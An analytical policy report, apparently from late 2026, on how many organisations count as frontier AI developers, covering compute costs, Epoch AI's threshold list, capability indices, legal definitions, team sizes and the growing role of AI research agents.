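An organisation counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained a frontier model; having the chips is not enough. Frontier models can be defined by their training compute, by their scores on a broad index of capability, or by law. Compute estimates for May 2025 alone give counts from 2 to 12 organisations. The most defensible count is five, and about six other developers could probably train a frontier model within a year.

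### What a frontier training run costs

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so its training compute depends on two numbers:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the formula gives about 15.6 trillion tokens.

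Many recent models contain smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token, so *N* should include only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for each token, would need 1.2 × 10²⁶, twenty times as much.

Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which makes it one of the largest runs with a public estimate. During training, an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, mainly because it has to wait for data from memory and from other chips. At that rate, the run would take about 347 million chip-hours, or 145 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

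The price depends on how long the customer commits to renting. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per H100 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The table uses the March price.

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Time on 100,000 H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 3 days | $16 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 29 days | $163 million |
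| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 347 million | 145 days | $816 million |

Shorter commitments cost more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a market median near $3.39 an hour, which would bring the cost of the largest run to $1.2 billion. Amazon's cloud service charges $5.97 an hour for prepaid blocks of time, according to *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025), which would bring the cost to $2.1 billion. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so a developer that can get them would pay less.

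These prices also apply only if chips are available to rent. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity for every type of chip was sold out in early 2026. A newcomer would probably have to sign a one-year contract, even though the training run would take only 40 percent of that year. At $2.35 per chip per hour, a year's contract for 100,000 chips costs $2.06 billion.

The developer would need much of the remaining time for experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a company wants to be sure its method works before it commits to a long and costly run. It finds out by training many smaller models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that only 40 percent of AI computing in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models that developers release. The other 60 percent includes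 serving customers as well as experiments, so it doesn't measure research overhead alone, but it shows how misleading the cost of the final run can be.

Some full-scale runs also fail. If one in four produced a model not worth keeping, a developer would need an average of 1.33 runs for each usable model, which would raise the cost from $816 million to about $1.09 billion. The developer must also pay staff to design the experiments, prepare the data and keep the cluster working, which the rent doesn't cover.

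### Developers above a compute threshold

Epoch AI's list of models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train has 33 entries from 12 developers. The newest entries date from May 2025. The table gives each developer's largest model with a numerical estimate and Epoch AI's rating of how precise that estimate is.

| Developer | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High |
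| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | High |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | High |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | High |
| Aramco | Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Low |
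| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | High |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | High |

Twelve developers reached 10²⁵ FLOP, but only xAI and Anthropic passed 10²⁶. Five had a model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI and Google also have newer listed models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Epoch AI gives no figure. Estimates for these could move the two companies up the table but would not add to the twelve developers. Meta's place depends on a model that was still in training when Epoch AI estimated its compute.

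Only 9 of the 33 entries have a high-precision estimate, because most developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data. For some of the others, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known and reads off the compute that matches the model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks.

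Epoch AI checked this method on models whose true compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so it would have wrongly put the model above 10²⁵. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the number of developers above 10²⁶ in May 2025 may have been one. The count above 10²⁵ could also be too low, because Epoch AI names 22 more models that it believes fell short of that threshold but cannot rule out.

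Efficient developers are easy to miss even when their compute is known. DeepSeek, for example, is absent from the list. Training DeepSeek-v2 took about 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from a model's scores would have given a figure 4.6 times as high. Conversely, ranking developers by compute would have put xAI well ahead of companies whose models were about as good. According to Transformer, Grok 4's initial training used more data than any other model's, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

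### Why a fixed threshold admits more developers each year

The compute behind frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so any fixed threshold soon falls far below the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will have passed each threshold by the end of each year. These are their median figures:

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
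| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |

Kumar and Manning start their forecast from total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They set aside a share for training and assign most of that share to the largest models, because developers have done so in the past. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They then draw models of random sizes until they have used up the compute in each size range, and repeat this 1,000 times.

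Kumar and Manning's 90 percent intervals for 2028 are wide, running from 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and from 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They also ran their forecasting model on 2020 to 2023 and report that every observed count fell inside its intervals. This is limited support, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which include the same years.

A threshold can instead move with the frontier. The median forecast for new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays at 14 to 16 a year through 2028. A regulator that wanted a stable workload could use such a threshold, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether a model will be covered, since a rival's larger run can raise the threshold.

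All these forecasts count models, and most developers have several. The May 2025 list has 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, the 77 models forecast for the end of 2026 would come from about 28 developers, and the 24 above 10²⁶ from about 9. The actual numbers may be lower, because established companies keep adding models to the list.

The share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run also limits how many developers can have matched it. If one run used half of the compute, at most two developers can have done a run that size. The largest run used 46 percent in 2020 but only about 10 percent in 2024, which raises the limit from two developers to ten. These are upper limits, and the real numbers could be much smaller.

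A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), supports the same conclusion. It projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In its pessimistic scenario, investment levels off and only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs, but 61 models would still have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. The number of models above a fixed threshold can therefore keep rising while the number of teams at the frontier shrinks.

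There is little evidence on how accurate these forecasts have been. After Illinois passed its law on frontier models in 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be well short of the 24 that Kumar and Manning expected by the end of the year. But "a handful" is a law firm's rough summary, and developers disclose so little that there may be more such models than outsiders know about.

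### Scores on a capability index

Scoring models on their capabilities avoids the problem of undisclosed compute and credits developers who build strong models with less of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index each combine results from many tests into one number. One can then count the organisations whose best model scores within a chosen distance of the leader.

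The count can be very sensitive to how far below the top score a developer may be and still qualify. Suppose six developers' best models score 100, 98, 95, 91, 90 and 84. A limit of 5 points gives three frontier developers, while a limit of 10 gives five. Points on such an index have no natural meaning, so it is hard to justify any particular limit.

A time lag is easier to interpret. A developer could count as at the frontier if its best model matches what the leader had, say, six months earlier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. A three-month limit would therefore exclude any developer whose best model is no better than the best open-weight model, while a six-month limit would include at least one of them.

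This choice largely determines whether Chinese developers count, since many of the best-known ones publish their weights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) provides a reasonable list of eight candidates: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute chose them to compare safety commitments, so each would still need checking against an index. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is also a candidate.

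A count by capability for June 2026 therefore runs from about three to nine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would qualify under almost any limit. Meta and xAI might drop out under a strict one, and the four Chinese developers would enter only under a loose one. The total of nine is uncertain because the four-month figure describes the best open-weight model, and some of these developers may be further behind.

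Developers can also raise their scores without making a better model. They can train on questions that resemble the test, try many settings and report the best result, or use far more computing power for each answer. They can also train on a rival model's outputs, which can bring a company close to the leader without giving it the ability to reach that level first. Keeping the questions secret and running every model under the same conditions help against the first two methods.

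An index also omits models that developers keep to themselves, which is a serious gap for judging a pause. If a company trained the world's best model and used it only internally, the index would rank the company by its best public model. It would miss a secret government project entirely.

### Definitions in law

Legislators have mostly chosen compute thresholds, partly because a developer cannot know its model's scores until after training. Under California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state should prefer definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

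| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Same | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Same | January 2027 |

The EU uses the threshold as a first filter to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose providers must meet extra safety and security duties. The European Commission can also designate a model that its developer has not reported, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

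On Epoch AI's May 2025 list, 12 developers reached the EU threshold. That is an upper limit for the models on the list, because the Act does not apply to models available only outside the EU. Kumar and Manning add that it may not cover image and video generators, though excluding those would remove no developer from the list. They also point out that companies that substantially modify someone else's model could fall under the Act, which would raise the count. Dozens more models have likely passed the threshold since, so the Act probably covers well over 12 developers today.

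The three state laws define a frontier developer in nearly the same words, as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards good answers. A company that only fine-tunes an open-weight model appears to fall outside SB 53, because the company itself must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

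To count as a large frontier developer, and so face the heavier duties, a company must also have annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois kept this test. Revenue is a poor sign of the ability to train a frontier model, because a start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors and train one while selling almost nothing. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company could escape the heavier duties for months. Revenue from affiliated companies counts, so xAI (now SpaceXAI) qualifies through SpaceX however little it earns itself.

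Brookings, a research institute in Washington, estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same analysis claims that no existing model meets the 10²⁶ threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current runs. Epoch AI's high-precision estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released seven months before California enacted the law, contradicts this, but the range of five to eight companies is still plausible.

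As of November 2026, five companies very probably meet both tests in the state laws: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a month on 100,000 H100s, and all five have had far more computing power than that. Microsoft, Alibaba and ByteDance have more than enough revenue, so the count rises to eight if all three have trained a model above the threshold.

The two Chinese companies belong in this calculation because, as Crowell & Moring notes, the laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use. The laws may be harder to enforce against a company with no American offices.

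New York will soon provide an official count of large frontier developers. They must register with the state by 1 January 2027 through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state must then publish a list of those that have filed, under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law).

That list will be a minimum because it will omit frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, companies that do no business in New York, and any that ignore the law. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid assessments. A year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.05% of the cost of renting compute for a training run like Grok 4's. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) also mentions an exception for academic research at accredited New York colleges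 and universities. The Illinois count may also omit government laboratories, because the engrossed bill in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "person" to include only nongovernmental bodies.

The legal count can also change when the definitions change, even if no company does anything. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update them. If the legislature raised the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP, the number of frontier developers would fall.

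A list of companies with voluntary safety policies is no substitute for a legal list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Epoch AI's compute list also has 12 developers, but only six companies are on both. Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42 published policies but are not on the compute list, and METR's 12 include none of the three Chinese companies above 10²⁵ FLOP.

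### Who could do it within a year

To replace a developer that paused, another organisation would need enough chips, money and skilled people, and the cost of entry rises as the largest training runs grow. If the largest run grew four- to fivefold a year after Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, it would use between 13 × 10²⁷ and 21 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2027. To come within a factor of ten of that, a newcomer would need 2.5 to 4.3 times as much compute as Grok 4, which would cost $2.1 billion to $3.5 billion at $2.35 an hour. If growth has slowed, as it may have given Transformer's account of companies putting their effort into efficiency, the cost would be closer to the $816 million for Grok 4's compute at the same rate. These estimates exclude experiments, staff and failures.

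Epoch AI estimates that the leading teams, at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Organisations other than the five big chip owners had about 5 million H100-equivalents, enough on paper for 50 clusters of 100,000. Most of those chips are in smaller clusters or in use serving customers, so the number of organisations that could assemble one is far below 50.

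Epoch AI's search for large models is a better guide. In 2025 it paid special attention to developers known to have enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance are not among the five that had come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Amazon, one of the largest chip owners, and Alibaba, which produced 11 notable models in 2025, should also be counted.

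The table gives a judgement for November 2026 based on this evidence. The five in its first row are the same five that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats as the largest frontier developers.

| Status | Organisations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Have trained a frontier model | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | 5 |
| Could probably train one within a year | Alibaba, Amazon, ByteDance, Huawei, Microsoft, Nvidia | 6 |
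| Have the skill, but may lack the chips or money | DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai | 4 |

The same five would qualify under the relative compute test and the state laws, though a strict capability limit might exclude Meta or SpaceXAI. The other two rows are much less certain. Oracle owns enough chips to be in the second row, but it rents them out and has no record of training large models. Aramco and Inflection reached 10²⁵ FLOP, but to match Grok 4 they would need runs 45 to 50 times as large as those on Epoch AI's list.

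Six of the ten organisations in the lower rows are Chinese, and these are the hardest to place. As of May 2025, the largest Chinese training run on the list, for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, had used about 8 percent as much compute as Grok-3. Epoch AI had searched Chinese leaderboards specifically, so it probably did not miss a Chinese model above 10²⁶. But the list stops before the models of 2026, and a developer with no published estimate may have crossed that threshold since.

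The main doubt about Chinese companies is whether they can get enough chips. US export controls limit what they can buy, although they can rent computing power abroad or use chips made in China, as Huawei most clearly does. If the record for computing capacity at one site has kept growing at its earlier rate, Colossus 2 now has about 1.6 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's site at Horinger has about 110,000. Huawei's site could then complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over four months, if it did nothing else and its chips ran as efficiently as H100s.

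DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable site of their own in these figures. They could still move up a row quickly if a larger company or the Chinese government gave them access to one, because they already have people who know how to train such a model.

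## Counting the people a frontier team needs

Estimates of how many skilled people a team needs to train a large model range from five to several thousand, largely because they cover different groups. Some cover a company's entire staff, including lawyers and salespeople, while others cover only its researchers and engineers, or the people credited on a particular model. The smallest group is the core staff, without whom the next training run would fail.

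### Total staff and technical staff

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the stock-market filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that about 56 percent of its staff are technical, down from 61 percent a year earlier. That implies roughly 3,000 technical employees, but many of them build products or keep the service running and have no part in training models.

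Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify these figures. Google is harder to count because its parent company reports one total of more than 180,000 people, most of whom do not work on the Gemini models.

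Two Chinese developers disclosed their staff numbers before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai's prospectus gives 883 employees in June 2025, 657 of them in research and development. MiniMax's prospectus gives 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74 percent of them in research and development.

| Developer | Date | All employees | Technical or research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2026 | 5,300 | about 3,000 |
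| OpenAI | March 2026 | 4,500 | not published |
| Z.ai | June 2025 | 883 | 657 |
| MiniMax | September 2025 | 385 | about 280 |

The Chinese figures are more than a year old, so the table overstates the gap. Anthropic at the end of 2024 was only slightly larger than Z.ai in mid-2025.

### How to read a credit list

When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a technical report that lists the contributors. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names about 3,300 people. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 names about 200, and Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 names fewer than 200. At face value, Google needed about 17 times as many people as DeepSeek.

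The comparison depends on whom each company chose to credit. DeepSeek listed about 150 of the V3 contributors under research and engineering, about 30 under data labelling, and about 20 under business and compliance. Counting only the 150 raises the ratio to 22. DeepSeek's report on R1, a reasoning model built on V3, separates 18 core contributors from everyone else, and comparing Google's whole list with those 18 gives a ratio of 183. That comparison is unfair because the 18 started from a model that colleagues had already trained.

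The order of names can also mislead. On the Gemini 2.5 list, the initials of the first few dozen first names spell out a sentence about the model, so an early place doesn't show how much someone did. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 group people by part of the project and list some of them several times, so counting entries would overstate the number of people.

Some of the gap between Google and DeepSeek reflects a difference in the work. The Gemini 2.5 models handle images, sound and video as well as text, while V3 handles only text. Google also designs many of its own chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and the Nvidia engineers who designed them aren't on DeepSeek's list.

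A fair comparison would apply one rule to both companies, such as counting everyone who spent at least half their working time on the model in the year before its release. Outsiders can't do this from the published lists, but each company could do it from its own records.

### How small a team could be

The lowest estimate from insiders is that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, an old model. It comes from a conversation OpenAI published in April 2025 about training GPT-4.5, then its largest model, which the company said had taken hundreds of people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 with everything the company had since learned, and his staff gave that figure. Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, says the tools and methods built for GPT-4.5 make such a small team possible.

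Repeating a result takes fewer people than reaching it first, because most of the original work goes into finding out what doesn't work. Suppose a team has 40 promising ideas, only four of them improve a large model, and testing each one takes one researcher a month. The first team spends 40 researcher-months finding the four. A team that already knows which four to use needs perhaps four researcher-months to add them. It also knows that the result is possible, which makes it easier to commit money to a long training run. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher in the same conversation, thought that just knowing the result was possible made the work far easier.

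The estimate of five to ten people therefore applies to a team inside OpenAI, with its code, data and computers and hundreds of colleagues to ask for help. It is a poor estimate of how many talented outsiders would be needed with the same budget. It also refers to a 2023 model that is far below today's frontier.

Anthropic's early years are better evidence of what an independent team needed. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that the company had around 40 people in April 2022 and released Claude the following March. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which competed with the best models of its day. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, reports that Anthropic grew from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year before November 2024. So a few hundred people with the necessary money and chips could work at or near the frontier in early 2024.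 DeepSeek had 150 researchers and engineers, which suggests a similar number.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for a model at the frontier of late 2026. Training runs are larger and developers do more training after the initial run, which would raise the number of people needed, but better software and AI assistance would lower it.

The number of core staff is even less certain, because a credit list does not show who could replace whom. A developer could estimate it by listing who could have fixed each fault that stopped a past run for more than a day. If only the same two people could have fixed several of those faults, losing both would endanger the next run. The developer could reduce that risk by training others to do their work, so the size of the core is partly a management decision.

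### Press estimates of elite researchers

News outlets sometimes report that very few people in the world can do frontier research. Reuters reported in May 2025, in *OpenAI, Google and xAI battle for superstar AI talent*, that the leading companies were competing for between a few dozen and about a thousand researchers. In 2017 The New York Times reported that fewer than 10,000 people could do serious AI research, a figure from Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI services.

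The Reuters range reflects industry judgements about which researchers are worth outbidding rivals for. This is useful evidence about pay, but it leaves out people who have the ability and have never had the chance to show it. Almost nobody can prove they can train a frontier model without access to tens of thousands of chips, so the number of jobs at companies that own or rent that many limits the number of proven people.

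Credit lists support a higher figure for people with some experience. The Gemini 2.5 list has about 3,300 names. If one in ten led a substantial part of the work, Google would have 330 such people, and other frontier developers would add to that total. Hundreds of people have plausibly led part of a frontier project, and thousands is a safe minimum for those who have worked on one. The number who could learn to do this work within a year or two must be larger. Contrary Research quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company hired "theoretical physicists who learn fast" alongside senior staff from top companies.

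### What people learn only from large runs

Much of what an experienced team knows is not in any paper. Some of it is secret, meaning the company could write it down but chooses not to publish it. The rest is tacit. People learn it by doing the work and would struggle to explain it fully, such as how to judge whether a strange pattern in a training run will correct itself or ruin the model.

People can learn things from large runs that they can't learn from small ones, partly because rare problems become common at scale. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour, and a university cluster of 100 would have one every three weeks. The university team could restart the run by hand, but the larger team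 needs software that detects the fault, replaces the chip and resumes training without losing much work.

Some faults are harder to find because they don't stop the run. During the training of GPT-4.5, according to Weights & Biases, a rare bug in a summation routine silently produced wrong results and took engineers a great deal of work to trace. Experience with one model also doesn't fully prepare a team for the next. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same system as GPT-4.

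This knowledge spreads when people change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-3, so its 40 people in 2022 included some of the world's most experienced at training large models. When people leave, their former colleagues still have the knowledge, so the number of capable teams can grow without anyone new learning to train these models from scratch.

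But one recruit usually brings only part of the knowledge a team needs. If a training run requires ten specialities and each engineer knows one well, a rival has to hire at least ten people or learn the missing parts itself. That knowledge also loses value as methods change. DeepSeek's V3 credits put an asterisk next to the names of people who had left, so one could look up where they went and count how many joined a competitor.

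Secret knowledge can spread without people changing employers. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said publishing what was driving its progress risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also acknowledged a commercial motive. If he is right about the risk, competitors could gain at least some of the advantage from a written account. Such knowledge probably matters less than computing power in determining who leads, given the earlier finding that developer-specific techniques contributed only modestly to progress at the frontier.

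### AI agents as research staff

All these counts rest on the assumption that people do the research. By 2026, a large part of the research at some developers was being done by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps such as writing code and running experiments.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports its main figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. On a scale developed by Epoch AI, leading means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached the top of the scale, where AI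 finds and solves a problem with no person involved.

Anthropic measured all of this itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries a risk. The 26 percent is a share of the work performed, which is different from the share of progress that would be lost without the agents.

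The 30,000 agents are also not equivalent to 30,000 researchers. If they ran around the clock, they would work about 5 million hours a week, or 24 times as many as 5,300 employees working 40 hours each. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, put the ratio for August at 6 to 1, and Financial Express gives 19 to 1 for the research organisations. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* points out that the 6 to 1 ratio counts only agents that employees direct, not fully autonomous ones. That omission may explain much of the difference from 24. An hour of an agent's work may also be worth far more or far less than an hour of a person's.

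### How much faster research has become

The increases measured at Anthropic are smaller for measures that are closer to what matters for capability. The code figure comes from an amended stock-market filing, which Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The last two rows come from METR's study, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

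| What increased | Increase | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Daily code per engineer | more than 45-fold | 2024 to July–September 2026 |
| Code commits (saved changes) per engineer | 5.1-fold | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Employees' own estimate of their productivity | about 12-fold | compared with working without AI |
| Rate of improvement in model scores | 1.9-fold | since October 2025 |

A simple formula shows how such a large rise in code can go with a much smaller rise in progress. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by:

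*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and agents make it 45 times as fast. The overall speedup is then *S* = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/45) = 1.96, so the project finishes only about twice as fast. Even if writing code took no time, *S* would be only 2. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to calculate how much faster a program runs on several processors. The Decoder applies it to Anthropic, where checking code has become a bottleneck because people still do it.

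Other evidence suggests that people have become the limit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on the company's claims. It draws on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that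 faster growth in training compute had not caused it. By this estimate, the company would have been moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without the extra help from AI (1.9 minus 80 percent of the 0.9 increase).

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports caveats from METR that give reason to doubt the acceleration is larger than this. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR treated the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence because employees gave it in quick Slack polls and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. Progress could still speed up further if agents take over more of the remaining work.

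Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic removed much of the evidence, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is real and likely to continue, though he concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in early 2026 followed by no change of pace.

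OpenAI gives a similar account in *Research acceleration* (2026). It reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments with agents, but it expects overall progress to rise by less because research has many other bottlenecks. People there still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Headcount understates what a team with good agents can do, but counting each agent as another person would greatly overstate it. The error differs between developers because a company can keep its best model for its own staff. Two teams of 300 people would have very different capacities if one had an unreleased frontier model and enough chips to run thousands of copies, while the other had to rent an older model from a competitor.

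A better measure would record both a team's technical staff and the computing power its research agents use. Anthropic's filing gives a rough version in money. At customer prices, the value of its internal Claude use first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026. This value is an upper limit on the cost of the research agents' work, because customer prices include a profit margin and the figure also covers sales and office work.

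Agents may also change which people a team needs. Junior staff fell from 27 percent of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026. If this continues, a frontier team could become smaller mainly by hiring fewer beginners, while still depending on experienced people to choose experiments and judge the results. In one future Anthropic describes, according to The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. A rival could then assemble enough people quite easily, and its main difficulty would be getting the chips and the agents.

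## Measuring how fast capability spreads and where ideas come from

Each layer's capabilities change over time, partly because the layers learn from one another. Capabilities spread down from frontier developers as other groups copy their methods, download weights and find cheaper ways to get the same result. Ideas travel up when frontier developers use methods from other groups' papers. A university group that can't train a frontier model today might match today's models in a few years, and it might already have published something that frontier developers rely on.

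### How to measure a lag

A lag is the time between one group first reaching a capability and another group matching it. Researchers can measure it with an index that scores every model on the same tests, by taking the follower's score and finding the date when a leader first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is therefore the time followers took to reach an older score, and it can't be used to tell how long they will take to reach 60.

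The lag also depends on which earlier model counts as a match. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was eight months old, but slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was five months old. Someone could reasonably report the lag as either eight months or five.

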